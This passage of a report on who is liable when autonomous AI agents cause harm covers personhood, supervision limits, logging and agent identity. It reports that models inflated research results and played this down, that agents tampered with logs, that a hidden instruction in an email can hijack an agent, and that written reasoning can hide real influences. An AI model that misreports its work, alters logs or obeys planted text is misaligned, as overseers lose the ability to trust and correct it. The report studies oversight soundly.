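They accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as in some Ubuntu and Confucian traditions. Western law often does something similar when it holds a company liable without dividing the blame among its employees. The theorem is therefore mainly a problem for people who want to divide blame exactly among individuals according to what each could foresee.

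### Making the AI system a legal person

A company is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. An AI system could have a similar status without being conscious or having human rights.

In January 2017, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee backed a draft report proposing to treat robots as "electronic persons". The report called for legislation on holding machines responsible for their "acts or omissions", according to The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'*. The full Parliament then asked the European Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", according to Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*. The most sophisticated robots would have had to make good any damage they caused.

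The European Parliament (2017) raised electronic personhood as only one of several options. In the same resolution, it asked the Commission to decide between strict liability and an approach based on managing risk. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

The idea still has supporters. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) recommends limited legal personhood as a practical tool for actions that the law can't satisfactorily attribute to a developer, operator or user. He argues that uncertainty about AI consciousness and the possibility of severe harm are reasons to build institutions now. Burgess imagines that the law might treat AI agents first as objects, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals.

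The case for personhood is probably strongest for what the Harvard framework calls a "wolf", an agent with earnings but no identifiable owner, because a court might seize those earnings to compensate the people it harmed.

The case for holding the AI itself responsible is weaker for inventions. In *Responsibility for AI Inventions*, Acosta and Cuevas-Badallo (2025) examine legal personhood as a way to deal with harm from things that AI systems invent. They conclude that it would create new problems that are arguably harder to solve. They prefer governance tools, and they discuss insurance, liability, patents and regulation. They describe their work as tentative.

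One difficulty is that an AI inventor may no longer exist when its invention causes harm. The coating injured workers a year after it went on sale, and by then the firm might have deleted the agent or replaced its model. Legislators would have to decide when an owner may delete an AI person, and who pays its debts afterwards.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose AI personhood altogether. They argue that human-like rights require a kind of consciousness that current AI systems are unlikely to have, and that treating AI systems like companies would be dangerous, partly because humans would lose control. They want natural persons to stay in control. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, whose model bill would make developers pay rather than the AI systems.

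### American states that forbid it

In 2022, Idaho became the first state to pass a law against AI personhood. The bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, land or the weather. Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

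*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills on AI personhood or consciousness since 2022. One aim is to keep humans accountable for harm. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood*), and the state House passed the bill 94 to 2 in March. A Kentucky legislator wants to go further and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

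The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these laws expires or provides for review as scientific knowledge changes. The criticism is fair, although legislators can still repeal them.

More immediately, the bans don't identify which human should be held responsible. They would defeat Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, but an injured person would still have to work out whether to sue the developer, the operator or somebody else. The bans also may not stop people from setting up an ordinary company with little money and letting an AI system make the company's decisions.

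### A legal person with nothing to pay

The main objection to AI personhood is that it could protect the people who make and use AI systems from liability. A firm could give a risky project to an AI person with few assets, take the profits and let the AI person go bankrupt when somebody gets hurt.

Supporters can reply that the same is true of companies, and that the law could require every AI person to hold enough capital or insurance. But Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents research by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that casts doubt on this reply. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide its business among many of them.

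Suppose a firm has 20 coating projects with $1 million in each, and one coating causes $50 million of harm to workers. If a single AI person owned all the projects, the workers could collect up to $20 million, or 40% of their losses. If a separate AI person owned each project, the workers could collect only $1 million, or 2%. If each AI person owned four projects, the workers could collect up to $4 million.

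Insurance may not help much either, because the entities may run on the same model, so one flaw could lead to claims against all 20 at once. Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives matter most in this situation, although under current rules the developer pays for only a small fraction of the harm.

A better reply to the objection is to let victims sue the AI person's owner and developer as well. This removes the liability shield, but also most of the reason for making the AI system a legal person. If the company that is responsible for the agent has enough money to compensate the workers, they can sue the company instead.

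### Who answers in the coating case

If a competent chemist would have spotted the danger, and joint and several liability applies, the workers could collect their full damages from any of the careless companies that had the money.

If nobody could have discovered the danger, the companies would probably have no negligence liability to share. On Goetze's account, they would still owe the workers help, an explanation and a serious effort to prevent the harm from happening again, although the workers couldn't enforce these obligations in court. The operator would be the most closely entangled, because it wrote the brief and put the agent to work. The developer would be entangled because it trained the model, and the contract laboratory would be much less entangled.

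Making the agent a legal person wouldn't help them much in either situation. They would still need a legal ground for their claim, and they could collect only what the agent owned. If the agent had kept a $400,000 profit from the coating, that would cover less than 1% of $50 million in injuries. If the firm had taken the profit, the agent might have only an unspent laboratory budget.

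## Can people supervise AI systems that work faster than they can check?

Someone put in charge of an AI system can fairly be held responsible for its work only if they can detect what is wrong with it. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) write in *Research with AI Agents* that "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility".

The five views all depend on whether people can supervise these systems effectively, though strict liability depends on it least. People who want a human to stay in control need supervisors who catch mistakes, and so do governments that want to inspect AI systems before harm occurs. Negligence law also depends on effective supervision, because a firm that skips a review is usually liable only if the review would have revealed the danger.

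### Two hundred results a week

Suppose a team of agents produces 200 results a week, and an expert needs three hours to review each one. Reviewing all of them takes 600 hours, which is full-time work for 15 people. A firm that can't afford this might review a random 10% instead, which takes 60 hours.

If four of the 200 results are harmful, the chance that all four are among the 180 that nobody reads is

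(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65

Even perfect reviewers would therefore miss all four about 65% of the time. Real reviewers would do worse. The last column shows the results for people who recognise only half of the harmful results they read.

| Results reviewed | Hours a week | Chance of missing all four, perfect reviewers | Chance of missing all four, reviewers who recognise half |
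|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 65% | 81% |
| 50 | 150 | 31% | 59% |
| 100 | 300 | 6% | 32% |
| 200 | 600 | 0% | 6% |

If four of 200 results are harmful, catching one doesn't stop the other three. Even reviewers who recognize every harmful result they read would need to read 198 of the 200 to have a 95% chance of catching all four.

Random samples are more useful for discovering that a system has a problem than for catching every harmful result. If a system produces 40 harmful results over ten weeks, perfect reviewers who read a random 10% of all results have a nearly 99% chance of finding at least one. But if the firm only removes the harmful results they find, about 36 of the 40 still get through.

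These numbers are invented, but the pace is realistic. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) describe a system called FARS that ran for more than 417 hours starting in February 2026 and wrote over 166 research papers, or about one every two and a half hours. Reviewing them at three hours each would take longer than the system took to write them.

Pal and Mueller built software that helps people choose which of these papers to read. It groups the papers by topic, shows recurring weaknesses, and highlights unusually novel papers. If a tool like this put three of the four harmful results among the 20 that people read, they could catch three in the same 60 hours. But the quality scores for the FARS papers came from an automated reviewer, which rated about three-quarters of them as acceptable. If that reviewer can't detect a danger, the tool may direct people to the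 wrong papers.

A firm can also reduce the work by reviewing only what it intends to release, as in the earlier example of five formulas chosen from 10,000. This doesn't help when an agent's individual actions can do damage, or when the firm wants to release everything.

### How well experts judge AI research

Three hours may be too little for difficult work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers not yet published. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

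Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement about what the experiments proved. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, but grading still took days, which is partly why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though both were confident in their verdicts. Few firms could find reviewers this well prepared for even one result a week.

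Less specialised reviewers often disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at the AI conference NeurIPS, in which separate committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found even more disagreement about proposals for AI safety research. They asked ten safety researchers to score proposals written by an AI model, with about six minutes for each. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers had discussed with a colleague and felt highly confident about.

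Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which a researcher had scored one proposal much higher than the other. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance. Models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals.

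The 77% figure probably overstates how well ordinary supervision would work, because it leaves out the close cases. It also measures agreement between experts, who could all be wrong about which proposal would work.

AI does much better when an experiment produces a score. *TasteVal* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, on eight AI research tasks. The experts first spent four to 16 hours studying the field. The model and the experts each designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for both. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. On work like this, a human supervisor who overrules the model might well make the results worse. The TASTE proposals have no such score, so it is much harder to tell whether the model or the supervisor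 is right.

### When the agent writes its own report

Busy supervisors may rely on an agent's summary of its work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) show why this is risky. Their organisation, Epoch AI, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of processor time.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Both models reported inflated results, which they got by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its records that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

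Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating research. The models' records exposed the problem in this case, but Lotz and Wenzel warn that such records are usually too long for people to review. A model's stated reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer.

Agents don't always exaggerate. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments and found none. Their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent's report is honest, or that it is misleading. Newer models still need review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

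Outsiders often have even less to check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined what the makers of 24 research systems had made public. The makers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the execution records or random starting values needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Only 38% had reported any method of checking whether a result was new. Ding and colleagues call this the "verification gap". The figure for novelty checks is less certain, because a second person who classified ten of the systems from abstracts alone agreed with the first classification only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for what was released.

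### Why people approve too much

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many mistakes those people catch.

Automation bias can make supervisors catch fewer errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that found it in experts as well as beginners. People who supervise a usually reliable system gradually stop checking it, and training and instructions do little to prevent this. The EU's AI Act requires that supervisors of high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, but on this evidence, awareness alone won't help much.

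In another experiment that Ghanem cites, Perry and colleagues asked people to write software with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that it was secure. A supervisor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is safe.

People may also stop reading approval requests if they get them often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. These figures don't measure how many mistakes each approach catches.

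A firm can improve its reviews by having people form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on the answer when they did this. In the coating case, a chemist could assess the formula before learning that the agent had rated it safe. This would take longer than clicking "approve", but it would give the firm a second opinion.

### Where checking is cheap

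Proof assistants such as Lean make some kinds of checking take very little human effort. An author writes each step of a proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It applies the same rules to proofs by humans and AI systems, and its accuracy doesn't fall as the number of proofs grows.

Formal verification is a form of human oversight in which people choose the standard and a machine enforces it. People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions mean what they intended. For example, if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone who wants to trust the result has to check that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and not some easier claim, but doesn't need to follow the whole argument.

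A verified proof can still be dangerous to use. If it shows how to break a widely used form of encryption, Lean can confirm that the method works, but not that anyone should publish it. Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about the world. Ghanem's example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Mathematicians and engineers proved it correct, but their proof relies on assumptions about the hardware, the startup code and the program that translates the code for the machine.

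Ordinary software is a little harder to check. Automated tests can run thousands of times, but they catch only the failures somebody thought to test for. Lotz and Wenzel expect people to spend less time reading lines of code and more time asking whether the tests check the right thing, especially if the agent wrote the tests itself.

They contrast this with a laboratory analyser, which can be tested against known samples and then used without rechecking every measurement because its task stays the same. A research agent gets a different task each time, so a good record on earlier tasks gives less assurance about the next one.

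Physical experiments provide an outside check, but somebody has to interpret the measurements correctly. The A-Lab team reported that its robotic laboratory had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how the lab had identified them. Ding and colleagues found only one system in their collection that used an outside check, a physical measurement, to decide what to try next.

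Toxicity takes much longer to test. A standard test for repeated inhalation exposes rats to a substance for 90 days. If agents produced 200 new formulas a week and a laboratory had room to test them all, about 2,570 would be in testing at any time. A shorter test would reduce that number but might miss harm that builds up slowly. A computer model can predict toxicity in seconds, but someone has to confirm its predictions on similar chemicals.

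Social effects can be even harder to check. Suppose an agent designs a new way to rank job applicants. A firm can quickly measure whether the method saves time, but its effect on who gets hired may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether that effect is fair. More computing power cannot settle that disagreement, so people need to decide beforehand what they would count as harm.

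### AI systems that check other AI systems

If humans are too slow to check an AI system's work, a firm could ask another AI system to check it. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human experts. One agent revised its paper through about 15 rounds of review by another AI agent, but the paper was never accepted.

This is encouraging but inconclusive. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good. The AI reviewers also made the most serious problems hard to spot among minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A more lenient reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight.

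Checking also works less well when the designer and the checker make mistakes in the same places. Ghanem describes this with a formula. Let b be the chance that the designer makes a harmful mistake on a particular job, and t the chance that the checker misses it. E means the average over all jobs. The probability that a mistake gets past both is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when jobs that are hard for the designer also tend to be hard for the checker.

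Suppose a coating agent does 1,000 jobs, of which 100 involve unusual ingredients:

| | Ordinary ingredients | Unusual ingredients | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Toxic formulas designed | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Checker's miss rate | 5% | 55% | 10% on average |
| Toxic formulas missed | About 0.5 | About 11.5 | 12 |

The checker misses 12 of the 30 toxic formulas, because most of them contain the ingredients it assesses least accurately. A firm that knew only the averages would expect it to miss 10%, or three.

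Human experts also make some of the same mistakes as each other, since some jobs are difficult for everyone. Two AI agents are likely to share more mistakes if they use the same model, or models trained on much the same text. For example, both may have learned that a dangerous ingredient is harmless. Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent, because companies often train on the same public data.

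Several studies that Ghanem cites support this concern. Panickssery and colleagues found that AI models rate their own writing more favourably than humans do. Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus examined 48 versions of a program that AI agents wrote to the same specification. Many versions failed on the same inputs, particularly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

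Using different models still helps. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from three versions, the average number of failures fell from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues combined five versions, but got less than half the improvement they would have seen if the versions had failed independently.

All of this evidence concerns either pairs of AI programs or AI judges. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether the AI systems that build, defend and test the same software fail together. He recommends checks that work differently from the designer, such as formal proofs and conventional analysis software. For the coating firm, a toxicity model built from laboratory data would probably be a better check than a second copy of the agent.

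### The moral crumple zone

A firm may keep a human supervisor mainly so that somebody can take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system is involved in an accident, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system and its designers.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots then put the plane into a stall. Much of the public discussion blamed them, but automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude before returning control to them in an emergency.

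The same could happen to a chemist in a variation of the coating case. Suppose her employer asks her to approve 200 formulas in a 40-hour week. She has 12 minutes for each, although a proper review takes three hours. If a formula she approved injures workers, her managers can point to her signature and say that a qualified expert checked it, even though the workload they set made a mistake almost inevitable.

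Supervisors can still deserve blame. If the chemist had three hours, could stop the sale and ignored a clear warning about lung damage, she couldn't reasonably blame the process. Whether she is to blame depends mainly on what a competent person in her position could have detected with the same time and information.

Like Baum and colleagues, Ghanem would rather have a person set limits beforehand than approve every action. That person would then be responsible for the limits they chose, rather than for thousands of decisions they had no time to read.

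### Testing supervisors with planted errors

The best way to test supervision is to plant known errors among the results and count how many the supervisors catch. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

Software security has some results of this kind for AI checkers. According to Ghanem, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) without human help in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The average cost was about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. We can judge the value of a check far better from figures like these than from a statement that a human or an AI system reviewed the code.

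A coating firm could add 50 formulas with known dangers to its agent's designs without telling the chemist which they were. If she caught 45, her true detection rate would probably be between 79% and 96%. The firm should also count false alarms, because a chemist who rejected every formula would catch all the dangerous ones. With 196 harmless formulas a week, a 10% false alarm rate would mean about 20 unnecessary rejections.

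The test needs to match the chemist's real working conditions. She might catch 90% of the dangers when she reviews ten formulas a week but only 30% when she reviews 200. The firm could repeat the test at several speeds and compare the chemist, an AI checker and both together. Ghanem would compare the AI checker's miss rate on the designer's mistakes with its miss rate on mistakes from an independent source, to see whether it shares the designer's weaknesses. In the example with 1,000 jobs, those rates are 40% and 10%, a ratio of four. A ratio of one would mean the checker was no worse at catching the designer's mistakes than at catching the others.

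High detection rates at the speed firms actually work would strengthen the case for holding supervisors accountable. Low rates would mean that firms should slow down or release less, and that it would be unfair to put most of the blame on the person who signed the approval.

Planted errors can only test whether supervisors catch known dangers. If no chemist could have recognised the danger in the coating, even a supervisor who caught every planted error would have approved it.

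## Can an AI output be traced to a human decision?

When a supervisor misses a danger, or nobody is supervising, someone has to work out afterwards who did what. In the coating case, the workers' evidence would at first be their damaged lungs and a tin of the coating. To identify who was responsible, an investigator would need to know who wrote the brief, which model the agent used, what the laboratory tests found and who let the design go to market.

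The five views depend on this information to different degrees. A negligence claim requires showing who was careless. A court that divides damages between several companies needs to know what each one did, and so does an insurer that wants to charge careful firms less. Strict liability requires the least information, although a claim against the developer would still require evidence linking its model to the formula.

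People also disagree about what it means to trace an output to a human decision. An investigator can usually trace an output to a broad decision, such as running an agent without a reviewer. Tracing it to a specific decision, such as choosing a particular formula, may be impossible even with better records, because no human made that decision. Arguments that existing law is enough mostly depend on broad decisions, while Matthias's argument concerns specific ones.

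### What a useful record contains

A provenance record is a stored account of which person or system did what, when and on what basis. King wants "complete provenance" for AI scientists. AI agents make this easier in one respect because, unlike human agents, they can produce detailed records of their activities automatically, as Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025).

A useful record would cover the job from the brief to the sale, and no single company would hold all of it. The record would include every tool call, meaning each instruction the agent sends to a tool such as a search engine or a laboratory's ordering system.

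| Entry | Who would keep it | What it could reveal in the coating case |
|---|---|---|
| The brief, with its author and date | Operator | Whether anyone mentioned safety |
| Model version and settings | Operator and developer | Whether the developer knew that this version overlooked toxicity |
| Permissions | System builder | Who let the agent make offers to buyers without approval |
| Tool calls and their results | System builder or operator, with the laboratory's own copy of its orders | Whether the agent came across a warning about an ingredient |
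| Approvals, including what the person saw | Operator | Whether anyone reviewed the formula |
| Changes to instructions or memory | System builder or operator | Whether a safety instruction existed and was lost |
| Hand-overs between agents | Operator of each agent | Which agent chose the ingredient |
| Release | Operator and seller | What the seller knew when it accepted the formula |

The tool calls would probably matter most, because the workers' claim depends heavily on whether a competent chemist would have spotted the danger. If the agent had downloaded a safety sheet that linked an ingredient to lung damage but carried on anyway, the workers could argue that the missing review caused their injuries, since a chemist who read the same sheet would probably have stopped the sale. If the agent had searched every relevant database and found nothing, the operator would have a better defence,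 although a chemist might know something that isn't in any database.

The brief and the approvals would help show who chose to skip a review. The model version matters mainly to a claim against the developer. If the developer's tests in March had found that this version missed half of known lung toxins, and the agent started work in June, the developer could hardly claim it didn't know. But the test results would be in the developer's files, so the workers would need records from both companies.

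Such a record can be long and still be readable. At one minute per action, a single investigator could read all 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack in about 293 hours, or just over seven working weeks.

Logging has to start before anything goes wrong. The abstract of a talk at a May workshop, published by NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, lists logs of the prompts given to a model among the records that organisations need in place before an incident. If the coating firm started logging only when the first worker fell ill, its logs would not cover the design.

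### How to detect tampering

OpenAI's agents sometimes interfered with logs during the Hugging Face attack, so an agent shouldn't be able to edit the record of its own work. A company that expects a lawsuit may also be tempted to change a few entries. A common way to expose such changes works like this:

1. For each entry, software calculates a short code called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character.
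2. Each hash also depends on the hash before it, so changing entry 40 changes the codes for entry 40 and every later entry.
3. Every day, the company sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as its insurer.
4. After an accident, an investigator recalculates the hashes and compares the result with the outsider's copy.

If no outsider held the hash, the company could alter an entry and recalculate everything after it. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, so the insurer never sees the formula.

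*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a more elaborate system in which secure hardware signs the records. The paper promotes a blockchain project and provides a design but no evidence that it works.

These methods can detect later changes to a record, but not entries that were false from the start or never made. A second company's records can help reveal those problems. For example, if the laboratory's records list 212 samples and the agent's log lists 209, somebody has to explain the difference.

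### Identifying the agent

A log helps a victim only if the victim knows whose log to ask for. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police did not know this at first. To address this problem, Alan Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which also proposes activity logs and real-time monitoring. An identifier indicates whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Unlike a watermark in generated text or images, it also applies when the agent uses outside tools and services. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that identifiers also indicate which developer is accountable.

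*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, discusses ways to bind an agent's identity to a person or company. In the coating case, the operator might register its agent and give it a secret digital key to sign each laboratory order. The laboratory would check the signature against a public register that also names the operator. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a framework in which people could also limit the authority they delegate. For example, the laboratory might see that this agent may order ordinary solvents but nothing hazardous.

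NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns that people commonly share their passwords with agents. The log then attributes the agent's actions to the user. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. It also warns that reflexive approvals undermine accountability. A recorded approval may show little more than that someone clicked a button.

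NIST has been working on this question since early 2026. In February, its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. That month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to make logs tamper-proof and how to connect an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They plan to publish a practical guide. Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October.

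The project will begin with agents that companies run on their own systems and will deal with outside agents from untrusted sources later. At first, it won't help an organisation in the position of Hugging Face or the police. This order makes sense for engineers, because a company can control its own agents, but people outside the company have the most trouble finding out who is responsible.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties every agent to a legal person. In the coating case, the register would help the workers identify the operator quickly, but a court would still have to decide whether the developer should share the cost.

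An identifier can also point to the wrong party. In May, cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including the American agency CISA, issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). TechInformed describes a scenario in which an attacker manipulates a trusted agent into doing something the attacker couldn't do directly. The logs may look legitimate because the agent acted under its own identity. An investigator would find the attacker only if the record included what the agent had read, such as an email with hidden instructions.

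### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Like the Act's rules on human oversight, these duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

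The Act's log-keeping rules, like its oversight rules, probably wouldn't cover the coating agent. Even if they did, the six-month minimum could be too short, because the injuries came a year after the coating went on sale. But the Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could expect a chemical company to keep its logs for much longer.

Article 12 is also vague about what to record. It gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The logs for those systems must include the time of each use and the people who verified the results. For other systems, a company might satisfy the Article with a log that records errors and system changes but omits the brief.

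American guidance is more recent but voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes collecting, retaining and analysing evidence among its ten practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take those actions, so applying the definition with confidence requires a record of the agent's instructions. Much the same problem arises under state laws on incident reporting, since a company can't reliably report what it didn't record.

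### What developers disclose

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model or agent, usually including its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. It can help establish what the developer knew before release. If the developer had warned in the card that the model often overlooked toxicity, the coating firm could hardly claim that it hadn't been told. But a card can't show what an agent did on a particular job. A statement that someone used AI is even less informative, because it doesn't identify who set the task or approved the result.

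*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an academic survey of leading agents, provides some evidence of current practice. The researchers narrowed 95 candidates to 30 widely used, general-purpose agents available by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public sources and sometimes tried the product, but they ran no experiments. A second person reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% responded, and companies gave substantive comments on just four agents.

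| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Users can see a detailed record of actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Users can see only a summary of the reasoning | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| Published technical details that let websites recognise the agent | 7 |
| Agent's web traffic imitates a human's browser | 6 |
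| Agent signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| System card for the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model | 4 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, or 56%. The share was highest for business agents, at 66%. Many of these agents run on another company's model, and the seller often leaves safety settings to its customers, who can't inspect that model. The seller also can't foresee every use. The coating firm and its developer are in a similar position.

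These figures measure only what outsiders can learn from public sources, and a company may keep excellent private logs that a court could demand. The Index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, so it wouldn't have included the coating agent or the models in OpenAI's test.

### Why a full log may not be enough

A log can show that an agent read a warning about an ingredient and chose it anyway, but not why. Many agents write out their reasoning, but that reasoning may leave out what influenced their choice.

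In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, so current rates may be quite different, but an investigator still can't assume that a model's stated reason is the real one.

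An investigator can partly solve this problem by rerunning the job. Suppose the coating firm's brief never mentioned safety. The investigator could run the same model 100 times with the original brief and 100 times with an added sentence about workers' health. If the agent designed a toxic coating in 60 of the original runs and five of the others, the omission clearly mattered, whatever reasons the agent gave. This requires the original model, which the developer may have retired, and saved copies of the web pages and test results that the agent used. Ding and colleagues found that the makers of most research systems don't release enough to reproduce a run.

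The law may not need a complete explanation. A court can hold an employer liable for a careless chemist without knowing exactly what she was thinking. It needs to know what she did, what information she had and what a careful chemist would have done. A good log can often supply the first two.

Long chains of agents create a different problem. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes research plans in which people and agents at several institutions pass tasks to one another. Suppose each hand-over has a 95% chance of leaving a usable record, independently of the others. With 20 hand-overs, the chance of a complete record is

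0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At 99% for each hand-over, it would still be only 82%.

One remedy is to attach the original brief's identifier to every task that follows from it. An investigator could then find the person who started the work even if several links were missing, but might not learn which agent added the toxic ingredient or why. The identifier also wouldn't affect the theorem on dividing responsibility, since the theorem concerns what people could foresee.

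Detailed records also conflict with privacy and trade secrets. The coating agent's log might contain the formula, customers' names and employees' private messages. Chan and colleagues consider how their proposals affect privacy and the concentration of power. The second is a concern if a few large companies end up holding everyone's logs. Operators could instead keep their own logs and give outsiders only the hashes. After an accident, a judge could order the operator to disclose the relevant parts and restrict who reads them. This would protect most secrets, though it wouldn't help a victim who can't afford to sue.

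### When the records are missing

A careless company may be better off without a log. In the earlier example, the company expected to pay $150,000 for an unreviewed coating, because the workers had a 30% chance of proving negligence. If a complete log raised that chance to 90%, the company would expect to pay $450,000. The log would therefore add $300,000 to its expected damages, before any storage costs.

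Courts have long been able to presume against a party who withholds evidence. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith wouldn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

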